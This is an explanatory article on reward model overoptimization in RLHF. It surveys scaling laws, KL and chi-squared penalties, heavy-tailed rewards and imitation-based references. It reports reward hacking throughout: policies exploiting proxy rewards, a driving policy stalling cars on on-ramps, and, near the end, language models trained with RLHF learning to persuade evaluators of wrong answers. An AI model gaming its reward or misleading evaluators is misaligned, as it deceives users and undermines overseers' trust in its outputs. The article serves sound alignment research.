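In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from those answers. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized a policy against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

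The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, these curves fitted the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and the decline was slower with larger reward models. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

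The researchers found these formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them. But the first formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

How much divergence is safe depends on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy reward, yet its true reward peaked higher. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

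Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to errors that appear as the policy leaves the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of every gain in proxy reward is real and the true reward never falls.

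### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then repeated the reinforcement learning with penalties of different sizes. At a given divergence, the penalized policies earned a higher proxy reward but no higher true reward. The penalty only made the true reward level off earlier, at a smaller divergence, so the researchers compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

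Gao and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the earlier evidence that a penalty keeps text fluent. Most of the earlier experiments compared runs after the same amount of training, when the penalized policy had moved less from the starting model, while Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far. In both cases, a developer might have done as well by stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment. A penalty removes the need to find that moment, but the developer still has to choose a good coefficient, which takes some measure of true quality.

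*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

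Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, no policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain more than

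$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit is the earlier square-root rule for normally distributed rewards. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the reward model has no information about the rest. The best of $2pM$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln(2pM)}$ standard deviations above average. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

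Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest true reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. For their smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. This result hardly distinguishes the first two, but tests with larger proxies and noiseless labels favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a frozen model instead of training a policy, so their results don't test the comparison with early stopping.

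### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty is an average over the policy's outputs, so it can be small even if the reference model would almost never write a few of them. In the earlier example, a policy that wrote a one-in-a-billion string 1% of the time had a KL of 0.15 nats. If the string's probability under the reference were $e^{-50}$, about 2 × 10⁻²², the KL would still be only 0.44. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty would lower the objective by 0.009, so writing the string that often would raise the objective overall if the reward model scored it just 0.9 above the average answer.

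Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this becomes a disaster. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The outcome depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

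$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{st}\,\Pr(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Suppose a policy produces outputs that score above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise matches the reference. Those outputs alone contribute at least 10 to the average score, whatever $t$ is. The table gives the policy's KL divergence from the reference when the reference's scores are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^3$ chance of exceeding $t$, and when they follow a standard normal distribution.

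| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy occasionally chooses rare outputs with extreme rewards. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy is hardly better than the reference, because nearly all its answers are the same as before. The proof shows that these policies exist, but training might not find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out such policies.

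The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. The smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores were also roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but ambiguous on random strings. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The Llama model assigned the highest-scoring string they found a log-probability of about −1,340. Training the Llama model to write this string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

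So these reward models appear light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. If they are, the catastrophic version of the problem probably doesn't explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that errors do no lasting harm if they are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(V + X)/\beta}$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. This equals $e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$, so $V$ and $X$ shift separately. If both are normally distributed, for example, true quality keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

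They conclude that real errors must depend on quality, and give an example of how little dependence it takes. Let true quality follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of the mean it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, if a program accepts only answers above some score and keeps raising that score, nearly all the accepted answers eventually come from the noisy middle. Their average quality then can't exceed 1, however strict the selection. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but under the stated distributions it is 1. Either way, quality stops improving.)

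### References that only imitate

All this assumes that the reference is safe to stay near. Developers trust human behaviour, but the reference is only a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the reference without being close to the people the reference imitates.

Suppose people never write a certain string, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The forward KL from people to the reference is only 0.01 nats, so supervised training does little to correct the mistake. If a policy writes the string half the time, the KL from the policy to the reference is 1.6 nats, but the KL from the policy to people is infinite because people never write the string.

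Better imitation doesn't necessarily fix this. In a situation its training data never covered, a good predictor should give some probability to many actions that no person would take, because the data doesn't show what a person would do there. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of those actions earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealized predictor that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives a model more weight the shorter its program is. The proof has three steps:

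1. For every model of human behaviour, there is another that agrees with it until some new kind of event happens, then acts to get nearly the maximum reward.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. With 100 extra bits, its weight is at least $2^{-100}$ times that of the first.
3. No data from before the event can tell the two apart, so the second model keeps that share of the weight.

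Once a simple event happens for the first time, a policy can follow the reward-seeking model for the rest of its existence, however long, at a total divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly.

Real language models are not ideal predictors, and the researchers say current systems are too weak to show this exact failure. They fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and a penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, a large pretrained model. Mixtral still gave simple behaviours some probability, and the policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the part of the argument about uncertain imitators, but not necessarily the claim that near-maximal reward comes from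 simple behaviour.

They propose instead a reference that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, rather than spreading its probability over guesses. The ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no way to test it.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The rare string with probability $e^{-50}$ adds little to the KL divergence because the formula takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

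$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

For a policy that writes that string 1% of the time, this is about 5 × 10¹⁷, compared with a KL of 0.44.

The χ² divergence also leads to a guarantee about true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $c$ on the reference policy's behaviour. Let $\Delta$ be the gain over the reference in each reward, measured in standard deviations. Then

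$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The standardized proxy equals $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. If the error has standard deviation 1, a new policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward. With $c = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the error accounts for at most 0.6 of the gain, so the true reward rises by at least $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations.

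The guarantee is conservative. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and $c = 0.8$, it covers improvement for the best policy under a KL penalty only up to about 0.9 nats, although the true reward may still be rising beyond that point. Ziegler and colleagues allowed several times that much divergence.

For systems that act over many steps, the theorem compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. In one of the paper's examples, a driving policy earned a high proxy reward by stopping cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so penalising behaviour that is rare under a humanlike policy would discourage it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the weight on the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, so a less reliable proxy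 gets a stronger penalty.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method adds the χ² divergence by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a common way to train on comparisons without a reward model. They prove that the method works well as long as the data covers the good policy they compare it with, even if the data doesn't cover every policy that training might produce.

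A χ² penalty isn't better in every way for keeping a model close to human language. With a pure χ² penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three ways of asking for the balls, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, "balls balls balls" gets a probability of 0.67 and "balls please" gets 0.33. A KL penalty with the same coefficient would give the repetitive phrase more than 99.9%. But the χ² policy never writes "I'd like the balls", the reference's most common phrasing. The penalty strongly resists making rare text common, and does much less to stop common text from disappearing.

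### When raters approve of the wrong thing

Penalizing distance from the reference model gives limited protection when the reward favors bad text that the reference can already write well. In an extreme case, the sign error in Ziegler's experiment produced fluent, sexually explicit stories. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord that halts a Toyota production line.

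The summarizers in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" went wrong without any bug. They mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries straight from the source. Raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked a summary made of the source's first three sentences even better.

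Copying had an advantage because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers themselves judged the model's summaries accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human summaries. The instructions didn't ask for copies, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. The penalty doesn't discourage copying, because copied sentences are good English and the original model also copied some of the time.

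Raters' labels may differ from what people want, for example when raters choose answers that only appear to be right. Gao's experiments can't detect such failures, because they use the score that produced the labels as the true reward. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines this gap in question answering and programming, two tasks where answers can be checked. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

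The second result on the questions arose because the perfect reward depended only on the final answer, so it did nothing to improve the model's explanations. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure, even when the answer was right. The imperfect reward led to wrong answers that people believed. A KL penalty doesn't directly correct either fault, because persuasive errors and weak explanations can both be likely under a model that learned from human writing.
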